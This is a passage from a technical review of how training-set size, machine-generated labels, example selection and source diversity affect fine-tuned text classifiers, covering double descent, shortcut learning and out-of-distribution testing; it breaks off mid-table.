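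The size of the gap is also uncertain. With 400 test tweets, a model at 94% accuracy has a 95% confidence interval of about ±2.3 points. All four encoders were tested on the same tweets, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across four separate experiments would be. The researchers also drew the 1,497 machine-labelled tweets only once.

Machine labels helped even less on a harder task. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, trained RoBERTa to suggest which of 57 attack techniques a software vulnerability makes possible, based on its description. They had expert labels for 1,207 vulnerabilities and used a 122-billion-weight Qwen model to label more. Recall@5 is the share of a vulnerability's true techniques that appear among the classifier's top five suggestions.

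| Training labels | Recall@5 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 243 expert | 0.556 | 0.114 |
| 972 expert | 0.673 | 0.177 |
| 972 expert + 297 machine | 0.655 | 0.169 |
| 972 expert + 984 machine | 0.651 | 0.151 |

The machine labels showed no benefit for recall, but the falls are about as large as the variation between seeds, so they don't firmly establish harm. The fall in macro-F1 with 984 machine labels is clearer evidence of harm. Extra expert labels were still improving every metric at 972 examples.

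In a single run, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy saw signs that 297 machine labels were harmful. With five seeds, the labels appeared to raise recall by 3.0 points, but the gain disappeared when the researchers repeated the five-seed comparison, because the expert-only models had happened to score low the first time. They traced much of the noise to choosing each run's best checkpoint on the small test set. Three runs with identical settings and the same seed had scored 0.636, 0.683 and 0.685. The table reports new runs, for which they chose checkpoints on validation examples.

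Before buying machine labels in bulk, a team can compare the labeller with its current classifier on held-out expert labels. The two experiments suggest that if the labeller does worse, more of its labels will probably not help. Qwen's labels had an F1 of 0.39 against the experts' labels, slightly below the 0.41 of the classifier trained on expert labels alone. Llama's labels for a sample of the tweets had an F1 of 0.92, while the encoders trained on human labels scored between 0.94 and 0.95, though the tweet scores come from different samples, so that comparison is approximate. In both cases the labeller was less accurate than the classifier it was supposed to improve, and only the weakest encoder gained from the extra labels.

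### Selected examples against random ones

Krause and Chang's comparison has no random sample of expert-labelled ads, so the evidence on selection must come from other studies, which often disagree. *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier comparisons of active learning with random selection. In one, uncertainty-based selection beat random selection across several datasets. Two others found no strategy that consistently beat it. When researchers repeated one of the large benchmarks, more than half of the strategies had no significant advantage. Gonsior and colleagues suspect that much of the disagreement comes from the experimental settings, including the choice of dataset, the starting examples and the number of labels per round.

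Random selection did very well in a November 2026 study of larger language models. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on subsets of three multiple-choice question datasets, from 1% to 75% of the examples. They chose some subsets at random and others by one of five measures of difficulty, such as how little probability the model gave to the right answer during training. No measure reliably beat random selection, which was often the best method. (Four of the five measures require training on the full labelled set first, so they couldn't have saved any labelling.)

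Pandia and colleagues attribute the result to coverage. They grouped the examples into clusters and compared each cluster's share of the full dataset, $P$, with its share of the subset, $Q$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q).$$

A value of zero means the subset has the same mix of examples as the full dataset. Random subsets always had the lowest divergence. Across methods and sizes, the rank correlation between divergence and accuracy was between -0.71 and -0.90. This probably overstates the importance of coverage, because larger subsets would resemble the full dataset more closely and give higher accuracy anyway.

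A more direct test was to pick one example from each cluster. On the three question datasets, this did about as well as random selection. It had a clearer advantage on Tülu 3, a mixture of many kinds of instructions. A model fine-tuned on 5% of the data, chosen this way, scored 62.6% on a general knowledge test, compared with 61.2% for a random subset and 62.2% for the full data. On a coding test, though, a random 5% did better, scoring 36.5% compared with 31.8%.

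Pandia and colleagues think classification with fixed labels may be different, because examples near the boundary between classes could be more useful there. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports that random selection also performed well in preference training, where a model learns which of two answers people prefer. One classification result favours deliberate selection. In *LLM on a Budget* (2025), a random forest reached 75% accuracy on one dataset with 2,200 selected examples, but never reached it with up to 6,150 random ones. The advantage varied a lot between types of model.

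None of these experiments has a class as rare as clickbait. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) comes much closer, with two tasks in which about 1% of texts are positive. One task is to find world news among other articles, and the other is to find hate speech against religious groups among social media comments. Every run started with 50 positives and 50 negatives, then added 100 labels in each of ten rounds. Random selection would find only about ten more positives in those 1,000 labels.

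Silcock and Löwe compared random selection with eight strategies, using 25 runs of each. The table shows three of these strategies. The last column gives the share of hate speech against other religious groups that the final model found in runs where all the starting positives were hate speech against Muslims.

| How the next texts are chosen | F1, news | F1, hate speech | Recall on groups missing from the start |
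|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Least confidence: the model is most unsure | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Contrastive: similar to labelled texts, but with different predictions | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Discriminative: least like the texts already labelled | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.55 |

Every strategy had a higher F1 than random selection on the news task, but most did worse than random selection on hate speech. Silcock and Löwe suggest that selecting examples by a model's predictions works when the model can already separate the classes fairly well, as it could on news. On hate speech, most of the comments the model flagged were false positives, so its predictions were little help in finding the remaining positives.

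The contrastive strategy is the closest to Krause and Chang's search for similar ads with different labels, and it has the same possible blind spot. If the prompted model labels every ad of a certain misleading kind benign, and no ad it labels clickbait is similar to them, the search finds no pair that includes one, so the experts never see that kind of ad. Testing on the evaluation set wouldn't expose the omission either, because the same search found the ads in it. To check for this, experts would need to label a separate random sample of the ads that the model labels benign. If one in 200 of those ads were clickbait, a sample of 600 would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one.

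## When the larger training set scores worse

A model trained on more examples sometimes scores lower than one trained on fewer. The extra examples may be the cause, but often something else changed as well. In a 2025 study of GitHub issues, the data source, the test set and the number of models changed along with the number of examples.

### The GitHub issue study

Aracena, Luster and colleagues (2025), in *Applying Large Language Models to Issue Classification*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to sort GitHub issues into bugs, feature requests and questions. The macro-F1 was 85.66 with 1,500 training issues and 80.70 with 15,000. They concluded that a larger dataset doesn't necessarily improve performance and that quality may matter more than quantity.

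The two datasets come from the 2024 and 2023 editions of a competition, and they differ in many ways:

| | Smaller training set | Larger training set |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 2024 competition, five named projects | 2023 competition, over 1.4 million issues |
| How issues were chosen | Curated by the organisers | First 10,000 of each class |
| Training issues | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| Models | Five, one per project | One |
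| Test issues | 1,500, from the same five projects | 15,000, from the 2023 data |
| Text cleaning | Better of two methods for each project | Not reported |
| Passes over the data | Tuned for each project | Not reported |
| Macro-F1 | 85.66 | 80.70 |

Each project in the first column had its own model, trained on at most 300 issues. The study therefore compares specialised models with a general one, as well as 300 training issues with 15,000.

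Class balance didn't cause the drop, because both test sets have equal numbers of bugs, features and questions. Chance in the choice of test issues didn't cause it either, since the standard errors of the two scores are only about 0.9 and 0.3 points. Too few updates is an unlikely cause, because each update used a single issue, so even one pass over the larger set takes 15,000 updates. The models trained on the smaller sets would have had between 900 and 3,000, if GPT-4o used the same three to ten passes that Aracena and colleagues list for GPT-3.5.

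The change of test set is a much stronger candidate. GPT-4o's scores on the five original projects vary by more than the drop:

| Project | Macro-F1 before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| React | 72.8 | 87.4 |
| TensorFlow | 67.2 | 88.8 |
| VS Code | 54.5 | 86.4 |
| Bitcoin | 67.2 | 80.0 |
| OpenCV | 65.7 | 85.7 |

With 300 test issues per project, sampling error alone would put about 5 points between the highest and lowest scores of five equally difficult projects, so the true differences are probably smaller than the 8.8 points measured between TensorFlow and Bitcoin. Even so, a model could easily score about 80 on a test set made up of projects like Bitcoin, however many examples it had trained on.

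Aracena and colleagues blame the Bitcoin result on poor labelling and unclear descriptions by the project's developers. They also say nobody curated the 2023 data as carefully as the 2024 data. But half of the 2023 issues they used became the test set, and wrong test labels lower even a good model's score. If the 2024 test labels were all correct and about 6% of the 2023 ones were wrong at random, accuracy would fall by 5 points without any change in the model.

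Tuning may also have favoured the smaller models. Aracena and colleagues searched for the best number of passes for each project but name no validation set, and the 2024 data contains only training and test issues. They may have held back some training issues to make this choice. If they used the test issues instead, the 85.66 is somewhat too high. Picking the best of three equally good settings would add about 1 point, assuming that for any two settings, one is right and the other wrong on 30 of the 300 test issues. The choice between the two cleaning methods raises the same concern.

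As further support, Aracena and colleagues cite an earlier competition entry by Colavito and colleagues, which scored 83.21 with hand-checked issues and 77.67 with all issues. By their description, the test issues were hand-checked as well as the training issues, so this comparison has the same problem. The drop from 85.66 to 80.70 is not evidence that more training data made GPT-4o worse, or even that it failed to help.

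### Testing both models on both test sets

The study reports only two of the four scores it needs:

| | 2024 test issues | 2023 test issues |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 1,500 issues from 2024 | 85.66 (five models) | Missing |
| Trained on 15,000 issues from 2023 | Missing | 80.70 |

The reported comparison runs diagonally across the table, so both the training set and the test set change. Comparing two scores in the same column keeps the test set fixed. Filling in the table would first require training a single model on all 1,500 issues from 2024, because the 2023 data doesn't name the projects, so nobody could tell which of the five models should classify each issue. Both collections come from GitHub, so any issue in the training data of one and the test data of the other would have to be removed.

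| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The larger set wins on both tests | The larger set is better, and the 2023 test is harder |
| The two tie on both tests | The larger set brings no benefit, and the 2023 test is harder |
| The smaller set wins on both tests | The larger set is worse, because of its size, labels or source |
| Each set wins on its own test | Matching the source matters, and the effect of size remains unknown |

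Claiming a tie would require an equivalence margin, as in any other comparison. A difference of 5 points would be easy to detect. If one model is right and the other wrong on 20% of the 1,500 test issues from 2024, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy is about ±2.3 points.

These four scores separate the effect of the test set from that of the training set, but the two training sets still differ in source as well as size. A comparison that isolates size would train one model on all 15,000 issues from 2023 and another on 1,500 drawn at random from them, with the same number from each class. If the models trained on 1,500 repeatedly score higher on the same test, with training length tuned for each set size, then adding examples does lower the score. If the models trained on the full set score higher, the original conclusion was wrong.

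The extra runs would be affordable, since fine-tuning and testing GPT-4o cost Aracena and colleagues just over $100 in total. Scoring GPT-4o on both test sets without fine-tuning would be even cheaper, but it would give only a rough guide to which set is harder. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o scored 67.2 on both TensorFlow and Bitcoin, yet after fine-tuning its scores on the two projects were almost 9 points apart.

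### Added examples with worse labels or another source

Adding examples can lower accuracy if their labels are bad enough. Khan and Misri's experiments with wrong labels give an idea of how bad. Laya, their ticket classifier, reached 84.8% accuracy with 1,413 clean examples. Suppose someone added another 1,405, with 40% of them labelled wrongly. About 20% of the whole set would then be wrong. At that error rate, Laya scored 83.5% if the errors were random and 79.4% if they involved easily confused options. The first drop is small enough to be noise, but the second is not, so doubling the training set with errors of the second kind would have lowered accuracy by about 5 points.

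Adding correctly labelled examples can also lower the score if their labels follow different rules. Suppose a company sends login problems to its accounts team and has 1,000 labelled tickets. It adds 4,000 tickets from another company, which sends login problems to technical support. If login problems are equally common in both sets, 80% of the login tickets in the combined set are labelled "technical support", and a model that learns this well will send the first company's login tickets to the wrong team. Viering and Loog describe this as a mismatch of objectives, because training reduces the average error over both sources while the test measures the error on only one. Adding more examples from the second company makes the mismatch worse.

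Model-generated examples can differ from real ones in subtler ways. In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions about long texts and to complete short stories. They varied how diverse the generated examples were, for instance by changing the number of topics given to the generator. Models trained only on about 30,000 generated examples always had a higher loss on real test data than models trained on about 30,000 real examples.

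Mixing real and generated examples gave less uniform results. Moderately varied generated examples helped when real ones were scarce, but highly varied ones made performance worse, probably because variety took them further from the real data. For the stories, a measure of the distance between generated and real texts rose from 2.45 at the lowest level of variety to 3.02 at the highest. Zhu and colleagues measured loss on text-generation tasks, so the effect on a classifier's accuracy could differ.

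For classification, too, the falls in score best supported by repeated runs come from machine-labelled examples. In the studies of cybersecurity tweets and software vulnerabilities described earlier, each study's clearest fall in F1 held up over five seeds.

The evidence that adding examples of the same source and quality lowers scores is much weaker. The drop in Lucca's email curve and the dips in the innovation study are both within noise, and Je and Raffel describe falls as rare across their 30 tasks. Repeating runs can also change the conclusions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* used LoRA to fine-tune a model with 35 billion weights and found that accuracy varied more between seeds than between any of the datasets or training recipes it compared. One additional training run overturned five conclusions the team had already written down.

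### A fall caused by the training procedure

Adding good examples can still lower the score if the training procedure doesn't suit the larger set. With a fixed number of updates, for instance, a larger set gets fewer passes, which may be too few to learn the task. A training loss that is still falling quickly at the end of the run suggests this problem, which more training can fix.

Batch size, the number of examples per update, can also produce odd results at particular training-set sizes. Yan and colleagues traced several peaks in the error curves of small neural networks to an interaction between batch size and training-set size. This could happen if, for example, 65 examples are split into batches of 64. The last batch then holds a single example, which can change the weights about as much as the other 64 together. A researcher who sees a drop in score at only one size should check for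 this before looking for a deeper cause.

### Double descent

In theory, more data can make a model worse even when the new examples have the same source and quality and nothing goes wrong in training. In the best-understood case, called sample-wise double descent, the error falls as examples are added, then rises to a peak, and then falls again.

It happens even in linear regression, the subject of *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019). Suppose that a model has $d$ weights and learns from $n$ examples whose labels contain random noise. With fewer examples than weights, many settings of the weights fit the training labels perfectly, and the usual method picks the one with the smallest weights. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, the expected squared error on new examples, beyond the unavoidable noise, is

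$$\lVert\beta\rVert^2\left(1-\frac{n}{d}\right)+\sigma^2\,\frac{n}{d-n-1}\quad (n<d-1), \qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n-d-1}\quad (n>d+1).$$

Here $\beta$ is the vector of true weights and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise. The first term is the part of the true pattern that the model has not yet learned, and the terms with $\sigma^2$ are the damage from fitting noise. With 100 weights, $\lVert\beta\rVert^2 = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, the errors are:

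| Training examples | Pattern not yet learned | Damage from noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 2.50 | 2.60 |
| 110 | 0 | 2.78 | 2.78 |
| 150 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 300 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Going from 50 to 90 examples more than triples the error. With 50 examples, the model has enough spare weights to fit the noise with small adjustments. With 90, it has almost no spare weights, so it can match every noisy label only by making some weights very large, which makes its predictions on new examples much worse. With 300 examples, it can't fit all the labels, so the noise largely averages out.

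The usual remedy is to penalize large weights. Viering and Loog cite a proof that this removes the peak when the inputs are this simple and the penalty strength is optimal.

*Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to neural networks. It defines the effective complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples the procedure can fit with almost no training error. More data can hurt when the number of training examples is close to this limit. In German-to-English translation, some models had a higher test loss after training on 18,000 examples than on 4,000. These models started from random weights and trained for a fixed, large number of updates. The researchers saw no case in which more data hurt if they stopped training at the best moment.

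There seems to be no clear demonstration of sample-wise double descent in a language model fine-tuned for classification. The closest results vary something other than the number of examples:

- Ma (2026), in *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 news articles, 20% of them with wrong labels. As the LoRA rank increased, the test loss rose and then fell again.
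- *LoRA-MGPO* (2025) reports a rise and fall in test loss during a LoRA training run.
- *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found a similar pattern in pretraining. The loss of models trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) went up at 200 passes and then came down.

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with scale, and suggests early stopping as one reason. Ma's experiments with an image model are consistent with this. Choosing the learning rate, weight penalty and stopping point on clean validation data reduced the rise in loss from 0.53 to 0.16, and training had stopped for every chosen model before it fitted the noisy labels.

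A fully fine-tuned model with hundreds of millions of weights can usually fit a few thousand labels easily, so it should be far from the range where adding examples lowers the score. The risk is greater for someone who keeps the language model frozen and fits only a linear classifier to its outputs. RoBERTa-large represents a text with 1,024 numbers, so a least-squares classifier with no penalty could do worse with 1,000 examples than with 500. A dip at that size would be a reason to add a penalty before buying more labels.

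Ill-behaved curves are also much more common for some methods than others. In Yan and colleagues' tests on tabular data, 5% of the curves for logistic regression were significantly ill-behaved, compared with 28% for small neural networks and 38% for linear discriminant analysis. The curves for linear discriminant analysis tend to peak when the number of examples is close to the number of inputs. Putting the inputs on a standard scale fixed most of the neural networks' ill-behaved curves.

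Someone who only needs a good classifier can guard against a drop in performance without knowing its cause. Viering and Loog describe a procedure that replaces the current model with one trained on more data only if the new model is significantly better on validation examples. This makes it unlikely that adding data will lower performance, but with a small validation set the procedure may also reject many real improvements.

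## Testing on data from a different source

A model trained on a few examples may match one trained on many when both are tested on data from the training source, yet fall behind on another company's texts, next year's texts or deliberately altered ones. In a recent experiment, going from 64 to 128 training examples raised accuracy by 5 points on the original source and by an average of 8 points on seven others. But in some older experiments with smaller models, accuracy on certain altered inputs fell as the training set grew.

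### How equal scores can hide a difference

A shortcut is a feature that usually goes with the right label but doesn't determine it. Suppose one company's billing tickets nearly always contain an invoice number and its other tickets rarely do, so the rule "invoice number means billing" labels 95% of its tickets correctly. Another company puts an invoice number on most tickets, so the rule labels only half of that company's tickets correctly.

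About 5% of the first company's tickets are exceptions to the rule, so a training set of 50 contains two or three and a set of 5,000 contains about 250. The shortcut works equally well on both sets. The larger set has more exceptions to learn from, but it also gives stronger evidence that the shortcut works.

Which effect is stronger depends on what else the model can learn. Suppose it could instead classify tickets by their meaning, and pretraining lets it do so with 90% accuracy. With 50 examples, classifying by meaning produces fewer errors than the shortcut in about one in eight random samples (if the errors are independent), so training will occasionally favour it. With 5,000 examples, it produces about 500 errors to the shortcut's 250, so training will almost never favour it. But if the larger set also teaches the model to classify by meaning with 99% accuracy, the errors drop to about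 50 and training will favour meaning over the shortcut.

The original test set can't show which of these happened, because exceptions are just as rare there. These two imaginary models tie on it:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the shortcut works | 92% | 95% |
| Accuracy on exceptions | 80% | 23% |
| Original source, 5% exceptions | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| New source, 50% exceptions | 86% | 59% |

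Real datasets contain strong shortcuts too. In SNLI, the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that a small model given only the second sentence got 61.6% right, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 89.4% for the same kind of model given both sentences. The second sentence alone therefore contains cues to the label, though this doesn't prove that the full model uses them. Training on a part of the input that shouldn't be enough to predict the label is an easy check for any classifier.

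The share of examples that contain a misleading cue can also matter. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared shares of 10% and 90% on mathematics, instruction following and questions about documents. The higher share often made models worse, but not always.

### Two predictions about the curves

Some researchers argue that a model learns a lot in pretraining that applies across sources, and that fine-tuning on one source gradually overwrites it. If so, training briefly on few examples would preserve more of it. Others argue that more examples, especially more varied ones, improve performance on every source.

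| View | Curve on the original source | Curve on a new source |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning overwrites useful knowledge | Rises, then flattens | Stalls or peaks early, then may fall |
| More and more varied examples help everywhere | Rises, then flattens | Rises too, and further with more varied examples |

Both views predict the same curve on the original source, so only a test on a new source can distinguish them. If fine-tuning overwrites useful knowledge, a model trained on a small set may do better on the new source than its original test score suggests. If variety in the training data matters more, the model may do worse there than one trained on a larger set, even when the two score the same on the original source.

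### A shortcut that grew stronger with more examples

The clearest evidence for overwriting comes from Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*. They studied the shortcut of assuming that two sentences with the same words have the same meaning, or that one follows from the other. This assumption is often correct, but "the managers near the scientist resigned" doesn't imply that the scientist resigned.

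They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on 16 to 512 examples per class, with five random draws at each size. They tested each model on its original dataset and on a challenge set, where the sentences share words but the shortcut often fails. In QQP and PAWS, the task is to decide whether two questions or sentences mean the same thing.

| Original dataset and challenge set | Original, before fine-tuning | Original, 512 per class | Challenge, before fine-tuning | Challenge, 512 per class |
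|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI and HANS (accuracy) | 51.1 | 84.3 | 62.6 | 54.8 |
| SNLI and Scramble (accuracy) | 49.7 | 88.1 | 64.7 | 50.1 |
| QQP and PAWS (F1) | 35.4 | 82.1 | 51.8 | 29.6 |

The shortcut gives the right answer for half of the HANS pairs, so a model that always follows it scores 50%. The averages don't show how far the models moved towards always following the shortcut. On one of the three types of HANS pairs, accuracy fell below 10% where the shortcut fails and reached 100% where it works.

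Models trained on larger sets also got more updates, so Utama and colleagues varied the number of passes through the data separately. The models began relying on the shortcut in the first few passes, and further training changed little. With the same number of updates, a model trained on 32 examples per class still did better on HANS than one trained on 512. The number of examples therefore mattered more than the length of training.

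Researchers designed these challenge sets to make the shortcut fail far more often than in ordinary text. The results show that the models relied on it more, but they don't measure how much accuracy the models would lose on another company's tickets.

Larger models may behave differently. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, fine-tuned seven sizes of the OPT language model, from 125 million to 30 billion weights, on up to 128 examples. As they added examples, the larger models improved on both the original data and HANS, while the smallest improved on the original data but still did poorly on HANS.

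### How fine-tuning can distort what a model knows

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, offer an explanation for why fine-tuning can hurt on new sources. Take a simple model that turns an input $x$ into features $Bx$ and predicts $v^\top Bx$, where $B$ comes from pretraining and $v$ is a newly added output layer. For one training example with the answer $y$ and a squared-error loss, the gradient for $B$ is

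$$2\,(v^\top Bx - y)\, v x^\top.$$

If a direction $u$ is at right angles to every training input $x$, then $x^\top u = 0$, and training never changes $Bu$. Training does change the features for inputs like the training examples, and the output layer $v$ adapts to those changes. On data from a new source, the model therefore combines unchanged features with an output layer that no longer suits them.

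The experiments compared full fine-tuning of pretrained image models with training only the output layer. Accuracies on data from the original source are averages over six datasets, and those on data from a new source are averages over ten.

| What is trained | Original sources (%) | New sources (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| The output layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| The output layer first, then the whole model | 85.7 | 68.9 |

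Stopping early didn't solve the problem. Even when Kumar and colleagues chose the learning rate and stopping point on the new sources, full fine-tuning reached 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for training the output layer alone. Full fine-tuning did better on two test sets that closely imitate the original data, so the distortion matters mainly when the new source is quite different. The measured changes fit the theory only loosely. On one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of new-source images just 11% less than those of original-source images.

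The study covers images, and its training sets had 20,000 to over a million examples, with no comparison of different sizes. However, its theory of how overwriting happens suggests a reason to collect more varied examples. Examples that cover new directions should leave fewer features unadjusted, while more examples like the existing ones should make little difference.

### Learning from fewer examples doesn't guarantee robustness

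If training on fewer examples keeps a model robust, then when two models are equally accurate on the original source, the one that needed fewer examples should do better on data from other sources. Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, using 14 datasets covering sentence inference, sentiment and finding answers in a passage. They trained models on subsets of different sizes, tuned the settings separately at each size, and interpolated between the results to compare models at equal accuracy on the original source.

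| Change that let models learn from fewer examples | Average new-source accuracy at equal original accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with a written prompt | Higher with small training sets; the benefit was gone by about 1,000 examples for inference and 130 for sentiment |
| A larger model | Higher for sentiment, about the same for the other two tasks |
| More pretraining | Higher for inference and sentiment, about the same for finding answers |

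The average trend reversed in some cases. When Liu and colleagues trained models on single sentences from film reviews and tested them on whole reviews, larger models did worse than smaller ones with the same accuracy on the original source. The researchers attribute this to the difference in length. If fine-tuning examples were the main cause of poor robustness, prompted models with no training on the original source should have been unusually robust, but they weren't.

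Accuracy on the original test set can also fail to show how well a model handles deliberately altered inputs. *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023) trained RoBERTa-base on 0.05% to 10% of each dataset, using either a written prompt or a new classifier layer. The prompt-trained models were more robust to attacks that changed the wording, even when both kinds of model were equally accurate on unaltered text.

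### What newer models show

There is little recent evidence, especially for training sets of 500 to 5,000 examples, the sizes involved in many practical decisions. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of accuracy at several sizes. They used LoRA to fine-tune OPT and OLMo2, an open model family from late 2024, on 32, 64 and 128 examples, with three runs each. The table shows the accuracy of the largest OLMo2 model (32 billion weights) after training on SNLI. There were two classes, so guessing would score 50%.

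| Test set | 32 examples | 64 examples | 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SNLI, the original source** | 67.7 | 92.7 | 98.0 |
| MNLI, many kinds of text | 59.0 | 72.1 | 84.1 |
| WNLI, pronouns | 54.2 | 61.8 | 73.9 |
| RTE, general inference | 53.9 | 61.1 | 70.9 |
| SciTail, science exam questions | 61.5 | 61.0 | 60.7 |
| HANS, misleading shared words | 52.6 | 60.7 | 66.7 |
| ANLI, written to fool models | 52.9 | 57.7 | 65.4 |
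| PAWS, reordered words | 57.0 | 61.7 | 69.6 |
| **Average of the seven new sources** | 55.9 | 62.3 | 70.2 |
| **Gap between original and average** | 11.8 | 30.4 | 27.8 |

With 64 examples, the model had almost stopped improving on the source it was trained on but was still improving on six of the seven others. If those seven were a random sample of possible sources, the average gain of 7.9 points from the last doubling would have a 95% interval of about 4 to 12 points. This interval leaves out variation between runs, which is large. On MNLI, for example, the standard deviation was 8.7 points with 64 examples and 5.1 with 128.

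These results favour the view that more examples help everywhere, and the rise on HANS contrasts with the fall that Utama and colleagues found. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because the OLMo2 results start at 32 examples and wouldn't show a fall before that. They also stop at 128, so accuracy on new sources could still fall with more examples.

SciTail is an exception. OLMo2's accuracy on it stayed flat, but OPT with 30 billion weights, trained on the same dataset, rose from 60.9% to 76.8%. On PAWS, OLMo2 improved while OPT stayed near 50%. Saved versions of a model sometimes do better on a new source than their accuracy on the original source predicts. Boglioni and colleagues also checked whether versions that did this on one new source did it on others. The answer depended on the model and the pair of test sets, so testing on one new source can't replace testing on the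 others.

Other studies fill in parts of the picture:

- Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, trained Llama-2-7B on 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 examples. On new sources, the fine-tuned models beat the original model at inference and at recognising paraphrases, and the best of them roughly tied with it on sentiment.
- *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) reports that performance peaked at 240 training examples and often declined with more. It tested factual knowledge, so the result may not apply to classification.
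- In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), all 14 fine-tuned models beat the best untuned model on the original data, but only three did on new experiments. The study varied the size of the model and not the size of the training set.

Even a large training set from one source doesn't guarantee that a classifier will work well on data from another. Alderete and colleagues trained their safety classifiers on about 29,000 requests, but the classifiers flagged 27% to 66% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 2% to 3% for a prompted model.

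Many learning curves, including Khan and Misri's, are published without a test on data from a new source. In *SeaAlert* (2026), which classifies the severity of maritime distress messages, macro-F1 began to flatten with about half of the synthetic training data. The researchers still used all of it for their final models and warned that real-world use may need larger and more diverse datasets.

### More examples or more sources

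Bigger datasets often draw on more sources, so a gain from variety can be mistaken for a gain from size. Turgeman, Shani and Shahaf (2025) separated the two effects in *One Joke to Rule them All?* by keeping the training set at 5,000 examples. They took these examples from one, two or three of four humour datasets and tested the models on the remaining datasets.

Going from one training dataset to two raised average accuracy on unseen datasets by 3.0 points for Llama-2-7B and 2.0 for Mistral-7B. A third dataset added 1.0 point for Llama and nothing for Mistral. Using three datasets instead of one, with the same total of 5,000 labelled examples, lowered accuracy on the datasets used in training by only 1.8 points for Llama and 0.5 for Mistral, even though each dataset supplied a third as many examples.

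Training on more datasets didn't always help, though. When the unseen dataset was dad jokes, Llama's average fell from about 61% with one training dataset to 57% with three. A well-chosen single source can also be as good as a mixture. Mistral scored 75% on satirical headlines after training only on questions from Amazon customers, and 73% after training on all three other datasets. The other two datasets alone gave 67% and 68%, so mixing sources is mainly useful when you can't tell in advance which one is best.

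One of these datasets also contains a likely shortcut. Its funny examples are one-line jokes, while its unfunny ones are news headlines, proverbs and ordinary sentences, so a model can do well by recognising the type of text. Mistral scored 95% on this dataset after training on it, but 51% on dad jokes. The unfunny examples in the dad-joke dataset are jokes that GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten to remove the humour, so they still look like jokes. Training on more one-liners from the same collection would probably not have fixed this.

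### Running the comparison

1. Choose several new sources before training, such as other companies or a later year, and keep them entirely out of training, validation and prompt writing. The rules for splitting by group and by time apply here too.
2. Have the same people label every source by the same rules. Otherwise a lower score may only reflect a different definition of the classes.
3. Draw nested subsets of the original training data, as for any learning curve, and choose the settings on validation examples from the original source.
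4. Test every model on the original source and on each new one. Plot a separate curve for each, using the average of the class recalls if the class balance differs.
5. Report both accuracies at every size, along with the gap $G(n) = A_P(n) - A_Q(n)$, where $P$ is the original source and $Q$ is a new one.

The gap shouldn't be reported alone, because it can widen even when accuracy on new sources improves. For OLMo2, it grew from 12 to 28 points while average accuracy on new sources rose by 14 points. To support a claim that 500 examples are as good as 5,000 on a new source, a study should compare $A_Q(500)$ with $A_Q(5{,}000)$ and set an equivalence margin, as it would for any other comparison.

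The new sources should also be different enough to reveal a problem. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, tested more than 20 models and found that some out-of-domain test sets give little insight into robustness. Adding altered versions of the original test items, such as tickets with the invoice numbers removed, helps as long as the right label is still clear.

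A few dozen examples from a new source are enough to spot a very bad model, but not to compare training sizes. In the OPT experiments, Mosbach and colleagues found that 50 examples could separate the saved versions that did well on HANS from those that did badly. But at 70% accuracy, a score from 50 examples has a 95% interval of about ±13 points. The source also no longer counts as new once someone has used those examples to choose a model.

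To separate the number of examples from the number of sources, vary both. With five sources, one can hold out each in turn and train on the others:

| Total examples | One source | Four sources |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 from one | 125 from each |
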